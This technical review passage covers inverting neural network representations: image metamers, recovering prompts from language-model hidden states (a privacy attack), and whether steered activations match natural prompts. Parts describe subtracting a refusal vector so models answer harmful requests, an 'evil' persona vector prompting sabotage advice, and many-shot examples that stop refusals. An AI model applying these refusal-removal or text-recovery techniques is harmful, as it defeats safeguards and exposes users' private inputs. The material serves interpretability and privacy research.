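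Over 100 images, the error rarely exceeded 20%. At the last layer it was 8.5% with a strong smoothness penalty, and the images contained recognisable parts of the original objects, sometimes in several copies. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". This is possible because the network reduces an input of 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours) to 1,000 at its last layer, so a great many images must lead to almost the same state.

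An encoder can also invert a recogniser. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained one that recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Such an encoder learns from natural images, so its output reflects what images usually look like as well as what the activation contains.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the unnatural matches experimentally in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. They started with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, and adjusted white noise for 24,000 steps to match each photograph's activations, deliberately without a smoothness penalty. They accepted a metamer only if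 its match was better, on three measures, than any among a million random pairs of training images, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. The correlations between matched activations were typically close to 1.

People then sorted the images into the 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on those from late stages of standard networks. The network still classified these late-stage images correctly, although many of them looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels. Training on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network, made the metamers easier to recognise but never as easy as the photographs.

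Each target in this experiment came from a real photograph, so a natural match always existed, but the search still returned noise. Similarly, when a search for a prompt returns gibberish, an ordinary prompt might still produce the same state. The gibberish shows only that some input can produce the state, not that the state arises in ordinary use.

The images a search returns also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a search that does not use gradients. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far more often, even though the metamers were closer to the original photographs. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly. They also found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers, which suggests that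 the search exploited quirks of one network. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) obtained natural-looking images by matching several networks at once. A steered activation exists in only one model, so matching it across several would require an equivalent steering vector in each of the others.

Separate evidence supports using natural inputs. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which images would strongly activate part of a network. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images made to activate that part, compared with 50% by chance. Real photographs that activated it made people more accurate still, as well as faster and more confident.

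### What changes when the input is text

The searches above mostly rely on small steps, which work for codes and images because a slightly changed code or image is still valid. Tokens are discrete, so following the gradient from one token's vector usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. A researcher can let the search use such vectors and replace each with the nearest real token at the end, but the replacement changes the activation and may undo the match.

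The easier search of Bau and colleagues doesn't transfer well either. The obvious equivalent is to search over any input vectors instead of only tokens, since if no vectors can produce a steered state, no prompt can. But Jiang and Haghtalab's proof implies that, for the usual transformer blocks, some set of input vectors always can, so this search would never show that a state is impossible to produce with a prompt. A useful version would have to restrict the vectors further, for instance to the region that real tokens occupy.

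An image recogniser compresses a large input into a small state, but with text the input can also be much smaller than the state. A 20-token prompt carries about 340 bits, while a single activation in Llama-3.2-1B has room for 32,768. Most conceivable activations can't have a very close match among prompts that short, so finding one for the whole vector would mean much more than finding one in an image recogniser. If the target is only a score along one persona direction, though, 340 bits gives the search so much freedom that success again means little. Rough matches to the whole vector fall somewhere between, because a small code can still produce a good approximation. StyleGAN's enlarged code has only 9,216 numbers, compared with three million in a large colour image, but they were enough to draw a convincing car.

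Unnatural inputs are easier to penalise in text than in images or sound. Image researchers had to invent penalties, and Feather and colleagues remark that for sound it isn't obvious what to use. A language model already assigns a probability to any string, so a search can penalise improbable prompts directly. The penalty will probably make the match to the internal state less accurate. When Feather and colleagues added smoothness penalties to their own search, the metamers became somewhat easier to recognise but matched less closely, and with the strongest penalty only 2 of 400 metamers from an early layer still passed their tests.

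## Recovering text from hidden states

Most methods for finding the text behind an activation come from research on privacy. A company can run the first layers of a language model on the user's device and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The user's words never leave the device, but the server may be able to work them out from the activations. A researcher who wants to validate an edited activation can use the same methods to look for a matching prompt. How well the methods work depends mainly on whether they are given the activations at every position of the text or only at the last one.

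### One token at a time

SipIt, the algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, handles the easier case, where the activations at every position of one layer are available. It also needs the model's weights, because it runs the model on guesses at the text.

A language model processes tokens from left to right, so the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately and compares each result with the recorded activation at position one. Only "a" matches, so SipIt keeps it. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the activations at position two. Only "a b" matches, which completes the prompt. By the injectivity theorem, almost surely only one token matches at each position.

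For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, this takes at most $T\,|V|$ trials. If the vocabulary is just a, b and c, a 20-token prompt needs at most 60 trials, although there are about 3.5 billion such prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

The recorded activations can contain some error. Let $\Delta_t$ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at position $t$, given the correct text before it. Suppose that the recorded activation $\hat h_t$ differs from the true one by an error $e_t$ with $\lVert e_t\rVert < \Delta_t/2$. The correct token $v$ is then less than $\Delta_t/2$ away, and any other token $v'$ is farther away than that:

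$$\lVert \hat h_t - h_t(v')\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert h_t(v) - h_t(v')\rVert - \lVert e_t\rVert \;>\; \Delta_t - \tfrac{\Delta_t}{2} = \tfrac{\Delta_t}{2}.$$

The source of the error doesn't matter, so SipIt would still return the original prompt if an experimenter added a steering vector shorter than half the gap at every position.

SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, so it rarely has to try many. It keeps a vector that stands in for the unknown token, moves this vector in the direction that improves the match, and tries the nearest token it has not ruled out. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90% of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt completely, in 28 seconds on average, though some took much longer (the standard deviation was 36 seconds). Trying tokens in random order also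 recovered every prompt completely but took about 3,890 seconds per prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. SipIt tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token, or about 60 tokens in Mistral and 270 in Llama. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates noise. The result supports that conclusion only if they ran the guesses through the unrounded model, because activations computed with the same rounded model would have no rounding error to overcome.

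A few months earlier, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) had described a very similar search. It has no proof of correctness, but it was tested on larger models and more prompts. The search tries possible next tokens in order of likelihood, as ranked by a language model. It averages about 100 trials per token and takes about two minutes to recover a 50-token prompt. The published algorithm accepts the first token whose activation is within a set distance of the target, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token.

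On 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, Thomas and colleagues recovered every prompt from each of the six layers they tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B they recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few errors came mainly from unexpected line breaks and hyphens. In these cases the search ranked a wrong token first and accepted it because its activation was within the threshold, although the correct token's activation was usually closer. Thomas and colleagues had tuned the threshold on natural text for this purpose, so even a carefully chosen threshold can accept the wrong text.

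The same group tried to make recovery harder by shuffling the entries of every activation and the order of the positions. They then compared sorted lists of values instead of the vectors themselves, and still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts. In another test, they added random noise to Gemma's input vectors. At the higher noise level, the model was practically useless, scoring 5.8% of its normal value on a general benchmark, but the search still returned text with an overlap score of 0.91 out of 1 with the original. That score is from the best layer, and other layers may have been much worse. Even so, a search can return sensible text from activations that are very unlike those of the working model. A researcher who recovers a fluent prompt from an edited activation therefore can't conclude that the activation was close to a natural one.

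### Gradient search without checking tokens along the way

These two methods are reliable because they try real tokens at every step. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a method that tries them later. It also works through the text position by position, but it first adjusts a vector freely until the model's activation fits the recorded one. It then lists the real tokens nearest to that vector, runs the model on each, and keeps the first that fits.

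The experiments tried to recover ten-token prompts, taken from web pages, from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 Small. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustments and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5% of 200 prompts. Much of the gain probably came from trying more tokens, since 10,000 is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. On a common set of 100 prompts, the more thorough setting recovered 96 and took 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt recovered all 100 and took 0.65 seconds per token.

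Most of the mistakes were in the most common words, such as "the", "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for these words are close together, so a small error in the search leads to a neighbouring word. Names, technical terms and digits, whose vectors are farther apart, were much easier to recover.

Their method also shows whether it has succeeded. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and measure the remaining mismatch with the target hidden state. For prompts that they recovered exactly, the sum of these mismatches stayed around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token increased the sum sharply, and every later position increased it further because the model was now running on the wrong text. By the end of the prompt, the sums for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. This check would be useful for validation, since an edited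 activation has no original text to compare with. But the difference is only this large when some prompt reproduces the target state almost exactly.

Searching for all the tokens at once is harder. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, look for a whole set of input vectors that reproduces the recorded activations, and afterwards replace each vector with the closest token. For deep layers they restrict the search, because the gradients otherwise become enormous (around $10^{12}$ in one case). They tested this on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers:

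| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Overlap in tokens (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56 |

The 4.0% result reflects a weak search rather than a loss of text in deep layers. In the same paper, an older method that received only the model's next-token probabilities recovered 25.4% of the same prompts. The model computes those probabilities from its last-layer activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information. Thomas and colleagues' near-perfect results at layer 26 of a similar model also suggest that deep layers retain the text.

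Exact recovery is also a harsh measure for these searches. Dong and colleagues never recovered a long prompt exactly, but they recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 87. Many of the errors were stray tokens from other languages in place of English words. A reader can still understand the question, but validation would require running the recovered text back through the model, since a few wrong tokens could change the activations considerably.

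HardPrompts, a gradient method that Yuxin Wen and colleagues published in 2023, searches for prompts that produce a desired result. It keeps a free vector for each position but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. In the SipIt test, it recovered no correct tokens after more than 6,000 seconds per prompt. A prompt with no correct tokens could in principle still produce similar activations, which is what an approximate standard requires.

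### When only one activation is available

The searches that recover text so well all use the activations at every position. *Hidden No More* (2025), a conference paper by the same group, introduced a defence called Cascade, which splits the token sequence among several parties, and reports that this protects the text. The injectivity theorem implies that the activation at the last position should be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it to future work. Without the earlier activations, a search can't confirm the first token before moving on to the second, so in the worst case it has to consider $|V|^T$ prompts instead of $T\,|V|$ candidates.

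*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how hard this is. It starts from the model's logits, the scores for every possible next token that the model uses to compute probabilities. The model gets its logits by multiplying the normalised last activation by a fixed matrix. There are far more logits than entries in the activation, so someone with the weights can essentially recover the activation from the logits. A search from the full logits at one position is therefore much like a search from a single last-layer activation.

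Their algorithm, SODA, gives each position of the prompt a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and improves these weights with gradients. At each step it checks whether the tokens with the highest weights reproduce the logits, and it starts again from a random point if it gets stuck. They ran it on 1,000 random token sequences of each length:

| Model | 1 token | 4 tokens | 5 tokens | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
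|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.9% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100.0% | 74.1% | 42.4% | 14.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every 20-token prompt from the activations at all positions, while SODA recovered almost no ten-token sequences from the output at a single position. Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. In TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from such stories and 79.5% of random sequences, both of up to ten tokens. With repeated restarts, it recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens. The researcher has to specify the prompt's length in advance, which multiplies the work when the length is unknown.

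Other methods did much worse on the same random sequences in TinyStories-33M. HardPrompts recovered 14.1%, so it can sometimes recover short prompts exactly. Greedy coordinate gradient, a search that swaps one token at a time and is often used to find jailbreaks, recovered 11.8%. A network trained to predict the prompt from the logits recovered 3.9%.

Random tokens are a hard test for trained inverters, which do better when they can rely on what people usually write. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained an inverter that reads only the activation at the last token of a text. A small network, the adapter, converts this activation into a few input vectors for a second language model, which then writes out the text. They trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and left the second model unchanged. The method requires many recorded activations from the model being studied,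 but not its weights.

On passages of 16 tokens, the inverter recovered roughly half of the words, though the result varied with the model and the layer. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for Gemma-7B at layer 26 and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 10, the best layer for each model. In Llama, overlap fell from about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens to about 0.36 for 64. The inverter recovered the topic much better than the details. For a passage about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards that mentioned 18 films, it produced one about the 80th awards that mentioned 14. Zhao and colleagues also trained an inverter on activations paired with unrelated passages. It performed far worse, so the original inverter was using information in the activation and not just guessing typical Wikipedia text.

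Their measurements compare the recovered text with the original text but don't show how close the two texts' activations are, which is what matters for validation. A passage about the wrong year's awards might have almost the same activation at the last token as the original, or a very different one.

An earlier inverter, Vec2Text, does make this comparison. John Morris and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text. It guesses a text, computes the embedding of the guess, and passes both to a second network that tries to correct the guess. Zhao and colleagues modified it to work on last-token activations and found that 50 rounds of correction did not help. The word overlap stayed at 0.38 in Mistral and fell from 0.37 to 0.35 in Llama. They suspect that last-token activations give the correcting network less useful feedback than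 embeddings do. The adapter and Vec2Text performed about equally well on Wikipedia text, but on summaries of medical cases the overlap for Mistral was 0.37 with the adapter and 0.14 with Vec2Text. The language models that generated the text differed in size, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

Some trained inverters use only what the model outputs. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovered 27% of prompts exactly from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 7B. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several consecutive generation steps. They recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts exactly as earlier methods, and in one case raised the recovery rate from 17% to 60%. *PTP* (2026) needs only the text of the response. It trains a model from scratch on text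 generated by the target model, to predict previous tokens instead of next ones. These methods match outputs, not internal states, so they are better suited to finding a prompt that elicits a particular behaviour than to validating an activation.

*InversionView* (2024) is the method closest to the proposed standard. It looks for all inputs whose activations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given activation, rather than for one original text, and a researcher then identifies what these inputs have in common. If they all mention the same city but differ in everything else, the activation probably encodes the city. To find such inputs, *InversionView* trains a decoder on stored pairs of activations and inputs and then samples from it. Ordinary sampling misses part of the set because the decoder is trained to reproduce the exact input. The paper also adjusts $\varepsilon$ until the inputs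 show a coherent concept. This is reasonable for exploring what an activation encodes, but doing the same when validating a finding could make almost any activation seem to have a match.

The main results for exact recovery are as follows. The rates are not directly comparable, because the models and prompts differ.

| Source | What the method reads | Does it need the weights? | Test | Exact recovery |
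|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Activations at every position | Yes | GPT-2 Small, 20 tokens | 100% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Activations at every position, layers 1 to 26 | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B, up to 50 tokens | 99.7–100% |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Activations at every position, last layer | Yes | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 66.9–97.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | Activations at every position, layers 2 to 32 | Yes | Llama-2-7B, up to 63 tokens | 4.0–52.6% |
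| Skapars and colleagues | Logits at one position | Yes | GPT-2 Small, 10 random tokens | 0.2% |
| *Language Model Inversion* | Next-token probabilities | No | Llama-2 7B | 27% |

### Activations that no text produced

In all of these tests, the researchers ran the model on a text and recorded the result, so some prompt always matched, apart from small errors from rounding or deliberate noise. SipIt's 100% is the rate for activations that came from a text, and it doesn't measure how often an edited activation has a matching prompt.

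The methods also differ in what they do when no prompt fits. If SipIt has the activations at every position, it will reach a position where no token in the vocabulary matches. This shows that no prompt matches exactly, because any such prompt would have to begin with the tokens found so far and continue with one that SipIt has just ruled out. The algorithms of Thomas and colleagues and of Słowikowski and Majewski choose the closest token when none passes the threshold, so they return a text for any input, and only the remaining distance shows that the text doesn't fit. A trained inverter also returns a text, usually a fluent one, for any vector, but the researcher has to run that text through the model to measure the distance.

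A failed search from a single position is much weaker evidence that no matching prompt exists. Skapars and colleagues point out that even a strong search can fail if the prompt isn't the length the researcher specified. For prompts of ten random tokens in GPT-2 Small, SODA missed 99.8% of those that did exist, so a failure there would be almost no evidence that no prompt exists.

The kind of edit determines which of these methods a researcher can use. Steering a model throughout a text produces an edited activation at every position, and the researcher can give all of them to SipIt. A researcher who patches a single site and only wants a prompt that matches there has just one activation and must use the weaker methods.

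Allowing approximate matches, as the proposed standard does, also makes SipIt much slower. The search is fast because only one token fits at each position. Thomas and colleagues note that if $M$ tokens fit at each of $N$ positions, the number of prompts to consider grows roughly as $M^N$. With two acceptable tokens at each of 50 positions, that is about $10^{15}$ prompts. A search can avoid this growth by keeping only the closest token at each position. But the closest first token may not belong to the prompt that fits best overall, and the search can't return to a token it has discarded. A search that recovers natural prompts perfectly can therefore still miss the best match to an edited run.

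## Comparing steered states with the states real prompts produce

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt, the token-by-token search that recovers natural prompts perfectly, on steered activations from three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). They tested two kinds of steering on ten prompts each. One added the "evil" persona vector at the middle layer. The other subtracted a refusal vector, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so that the model would answer requests it normally refuses.

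### The closest tokens spell the original question

SipIt recovered the unedited prompts in all three models, so the search itself worked. It failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt. The best token was at a distance of about zero from natural activations but far from steered ones.

This failure shows that no prompt can reproduce the whole steered run. With no earlier text at the first position, the model has only one possible state there for each token in the vocabulary, and the search compared the steered state with all of them. But this was already clear from the proof that steered states almost surely have no exact preimage, and a much weaker edit would have failed in the same way. The result also doesn't show whether a prompt can reproduce the steered state at the end of the question, where the candidates include states that follow any earlier text.

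Mishra and colleagues then let the search continue with the closest token at each position. In most cases these tokens spelled out the original prompt. For the question about getting ahead quickly at work, the search returned exactly the same question, and the unedited model answered it with its usual harmless advice. A few refusal prompts came back with small errors, such as a wrong marker at the end. In Llama, the search kept returning roughly the original prompt even when the researchers made the vector much stronger.

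They found this surprising and concluded that another prompt can't imitate the shift that steering causes. There is a simpler geometric explanation. Let $h$ be the natural activation at some position, and let $h'$ be the activation with a different token there. The steered activation is $h+\alpha v$, so it is at a distance of $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$ from $h$. It is farther than that from $h'$ whenever

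$$2\alpha\, v\cdot(h'-h) < \lVert h'-h\rVert^2 .$$

A persona vector is an average over many answers, in which the differences between individual words largely cancel out, so it is probably close to perpendicular to most of the differences $h'-h$. This keeps the left-hand side small, and the vector can then be very long without bringing the state closer to any other token. On this reading, the experiment shows that swapping one word of a career question for another doesn't move the model in the "evil" direction. A page of malicious conversation before the question might, but SipIt can't find such a prompt because it only considers prompts of the same length as the original.

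The result exposes a problem with the proposed standard. The closest prompt the search found is the unedited question, and its distance from the steered state is the length of the steering vector. If the tolerance were that large, the question itself would count as a matching natural input, and the model's harmless answer to it would refute the finding.

The closest text is also a poor guide to what an activation does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are vectors that researchers train to make a frozen model perform a task and then feed to the model alongside the input, as if they were tokens. To read such a prompt, one can replace each vector with the token whose own vector is most similar. Khashabi and colleagues trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks in GPT-2 Large, and at the same time pulled each one towards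 a text that they had chosen in advance:

$$\text{task loss}(p) + \gamma\,\text{distance}(p, \text{text})$$

The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the tasks, the trained prompts read almost exactly like the chosen text, with an average word overlap of 94% to 98%, and lost 0.6% to 2.0% of their accuracy in relative terms. The exception was TREC, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where the overlap was 86% and the loss 2.3%. A prompt that makes the model classify film reviews can therefore read like instructions for a different task, or like a piece of code. Four-token prompts were harder to match to the chosen text, with an overlap below 60%, and prompts for larger models were easier to match.

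Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts to mislead, so their result doesn't show that steered states usually have misleading readings. They also compared vectors at the model's input, whereas SipIt runs the model on each token and compares the results at the edited layer. But the same kind of mismatch occurred with the persona vector, where the closest text to the steered state was an innocent question about careers and the model recommended sabotage.

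### Prompts that produce the same behaviour

Mishra and colleagues also tried prompts longer than the original, using the refusal vector. They began each prompt with between 1 and 64 examples, each a request the model would normally refuse followed by the steered model's answer. Enough of these examples can lead a model to answer the next request as well. After the examples, they added a test request and the steered model's answer to it. They then ran the unedited model on the whole text and measured how far its activations on the test request and answer were from the steered ones.

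In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as the number of examples increased. Yet with 32 and 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, so its behaviour became more like the steered model's even as its activations moved further away. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly and refusals followed a different pattern. No set of examples brought their activations close to the steered ones either. Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms.

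The distances don't establish this. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the examples make to an activation, and split it into a part along the steering direction, $\Delta_{\parallel}$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\Delta_{\perp}$. The squared distance to the steered state is then

$$\lVert \Delta - \alpha v\rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_{\parallel} - \alpha v\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\perp}\rVert^2 .$$

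Suppose that steering moves the state by 5 units, and that the examples move it by the same 5 units in the same direction and by another 12 units in other directions. Some of this extra movement is inevitable, because 64 examples also change the topic, format and length of the text. The state with examples would be 12 units from the steered state, while the state without examples would be only 5 units away. The examples would therefore seem to match steering less well than no examples, even though they had reproduced the edit in full. To tell whether the mechanisms differ, one would have to measure movement along the steering direction separately.

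The behavioural similarity is also loose, because Mishra and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. In one of their samples with 64 examples, the model misunderstood the request and wrote something harmless, which would still count as a success.

They report preliminary attempts with other methods, again for the refusal vector. They used GEPA, which improves a prompt over many rounds, to search for prompts that made the model produce the steered answer. It typically returned prompts that quoted the beginning of that answer and told the model to continue, and these didn't work. Llama-3.2-1B could copy a steered answer word for word from its prompt, but its activations on the copied words still didn't match the steered ones, a clear example of identical output from different internal states. This isn't surprising, since copying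 a text requires different information from composing it.

Mishra and colleagues also trained soft prefixes, which are continuous prompts placed before the text. None of these prefixes, each 1 to 15 vectors long and trained for a particular prompt, made the model reproduce the steered answer. When they replaced the vectors with the nearest real tokens, the model refused. This second failure adds little to the first, because the nearest tokens are an unreliable guide to what the vectors do.

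These results come from three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, one persona and twenty test prompts, except for the GEPA attempt, which is illustrated with Llama-3.1-8B. A bigger weakness is that almost none of the methods were designed to minimise the measured distance. SipIt is, but it fixes one token at a time and keeps the original length. The examples were not chosen for their distance from the steered state, and GEPA and the soft prefixes were optimised to match the steered text instead of the steered activations. The experiments show that several obvious candidates fail, but they are weak evidence that no prompt comes close to the steered state.

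For a persona vector, the most obvious candidate is the malicious instruction used to construct it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare steering with instructions of this kind. They take an answer that the model gave under a persona instruction, run the model on it with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations. This gives the change that the instruction makes at each token $i$:

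$$\Delta_{\text{prompt},i} = h_i(\text{with instruction}) - h_i(\text{without})$$

They then measure how well a steering method reproduces that change:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt},i} - \Delta_{\text{steer},i}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt},i}\rVert}$$

An error of 0 would be a perfect match, and an error of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. The point of comparison is the same error calculated between different instructions for the same persona. This is sensible because even two instructions with the same purpose don't put the model into the same state, and one can't expect a steering vector to come closer than that.

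The usual steering vectors turned out to be a poor imitation of instructions. An instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained new edits to reproduce the activations under the instruction, and let the strength depend on the activation at each token. They compared methods on three personas, "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", with each method's strength set so that the answers scored 80 for coherence:

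| Single-layer edit | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Constant vector trained to match prompted activations | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| The same training, with a strength that varies by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

The numbers are average scores for how strongly the answers expressed the persona. Edits that imitated prompted states mostly controlled the model better, which suggests that difference-of-means vectors work less well because they depart from those states. But for instructions about format, such as writing in a given number of sections, edits trained only to produce the right text usually worked better, and for several types of instruction the training hardly reduced the mismatch in activations. A single direction apparently can't capture what those instructions do, so changing a steering vector's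 strength wouldn't make it match them.

### Whether steering and examples are equivalent

The experiment with added examples was partly a reply to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who argue that examples and steering vectors control a model in the same basic way. On their account, the model has a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Steering changes its prior belief, the one it holds before seeing any evidence, and each example in the prompt adds evidence. In terms of log odds the two effects add up:

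$$\log\frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the model's initial leaning. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

According to the formula, steering can replace examples. With the made-up values $a=2$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model needs 64 examples without steering before the persona becomes more likely than not, because $0.5\sqrt{64}=4$. With a steering strength of 1, it needs only 16.

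Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas in Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw up to 128 examples and then said whether it would make a given statement. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the probabilities of the model's answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual values. They also predicted how many examples the model would need before its behaviour switched, with a correlation of 0.97. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a vector that merely favoured one word could not have produced these results.

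The account applies only to moderate steering. The predicted pattern held at strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues explain that very strong steering pushes activations into a region where the model's belief is no longer defined. Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with the persona vector. Llama and Gemma produced garbage at a strength of 2, so the team chose a strength of 1 by inspecting the answers.

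Mishra and colleagues call the belief account "a useful abstraction" but argue that it doesn't hold inside the model, because steering can produce states that no set of examples reproduces. This is a good objection to the claim that the two methods produce the same state, but the formula doesn't require them to. It describes one number, and two activations can match on that number while differing in thousands of others. The increasing distances in Llama are therefore compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' near-perfect predictions.

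The predictions don't show that examples and steering act on the same internal variable. Their effects on the final choice between "Yes" and "No" could add up even if they acted through different variables. One of Bigelow and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with a shared variable. They computed steering vectors from prompts with several examples and scaled them to the same length as vectors from single questions. If examples move the model along the steering direction, these vectors should have worked at least as well, but they were weaker. Bigelow and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained. A more direct test would be to track unedited activations along the steering direction as the number of examples grows and check whether they follow the term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

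Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, look for an equivalence at an intermediate point, in what later tokens receive through attention. Suppose that a prompt ends with token $t$ and someone appends one more token, $p$. A later token takes a weighted average over the earlier ones. Write $a_t$ and $a_p$ for the weights that it gives to these two tokens before normalisation, and $u_t$ and $u_p$ for the information it takes from them. To get the same effect without the extra token, an edit to $t$ has to give it the weight $a_t+a_p$ and the content

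$$\frac{a_t u_t + a_p u_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

One edit that does this is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z .$$

The first term mixes in the right share of the appended token. The vector $z$ affects how much attention the token receives but not the information it passes on, and the number $c$ sets the total weight. Such an edit exists under mild conditions, and it makes the output of that attention head exactly the same as with the appended token.

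The edit depends on which later token is attending, and it applies to one head in one layer, with everything else held fixed. It still works for other tokens only if they attend to the context in a sufficiently similar way. This is harder with longer prompts or edits that cover more positions, and in a test on OLMo 3 7B the errors tended to grow in both cases. Zhu and Zhu write that their analysis doesn't establish equivalence during free generation. The edited token itself also remains in an artificial state, even though later tokens receive the same information from it as they would from a real prompt, so a steering vector can at most match a prompt's effect on what follows.

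Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of the prompt often keeps much of the effect of steering every token, and does less damage to the model's other abilities. A researcher who edits one position needs a natural match for only one activation, but has only the weaker search methods available to find it.

### Starting from a prompt that does the task

Shih and colleagues avoided the search by starting with a natural prompt that makes the model do the task. They used function vectors, a kind of steering vector built from the outputs of attention heads. For English-to-Spanish translation, the prompt contains ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled version pairs the English words with the wrong Spanish ones, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. To build the vector, they found the heads whose outputs do most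 to restore the right answer when inserted into shuffled prompts, then averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. They added the result to the last token of a shuffled prompt.

If a function vector works by recreating the state that the model naturally enters when it does the task, then copying that natural state into the shuffled run should work at least as well as the vector. The vector should also still work when the researcher shrinks it to the size of the natural difference between the correct and shuffled runs.

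Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts in each of two models. They measured how much each edit raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and divided this by the gain from a reference edit. The reference edit copied the last token's natural activations at the chosen layer and every later layer, and it produced the right answer for all 64 prompts in both models.

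| Edit to the last token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at all remaining layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
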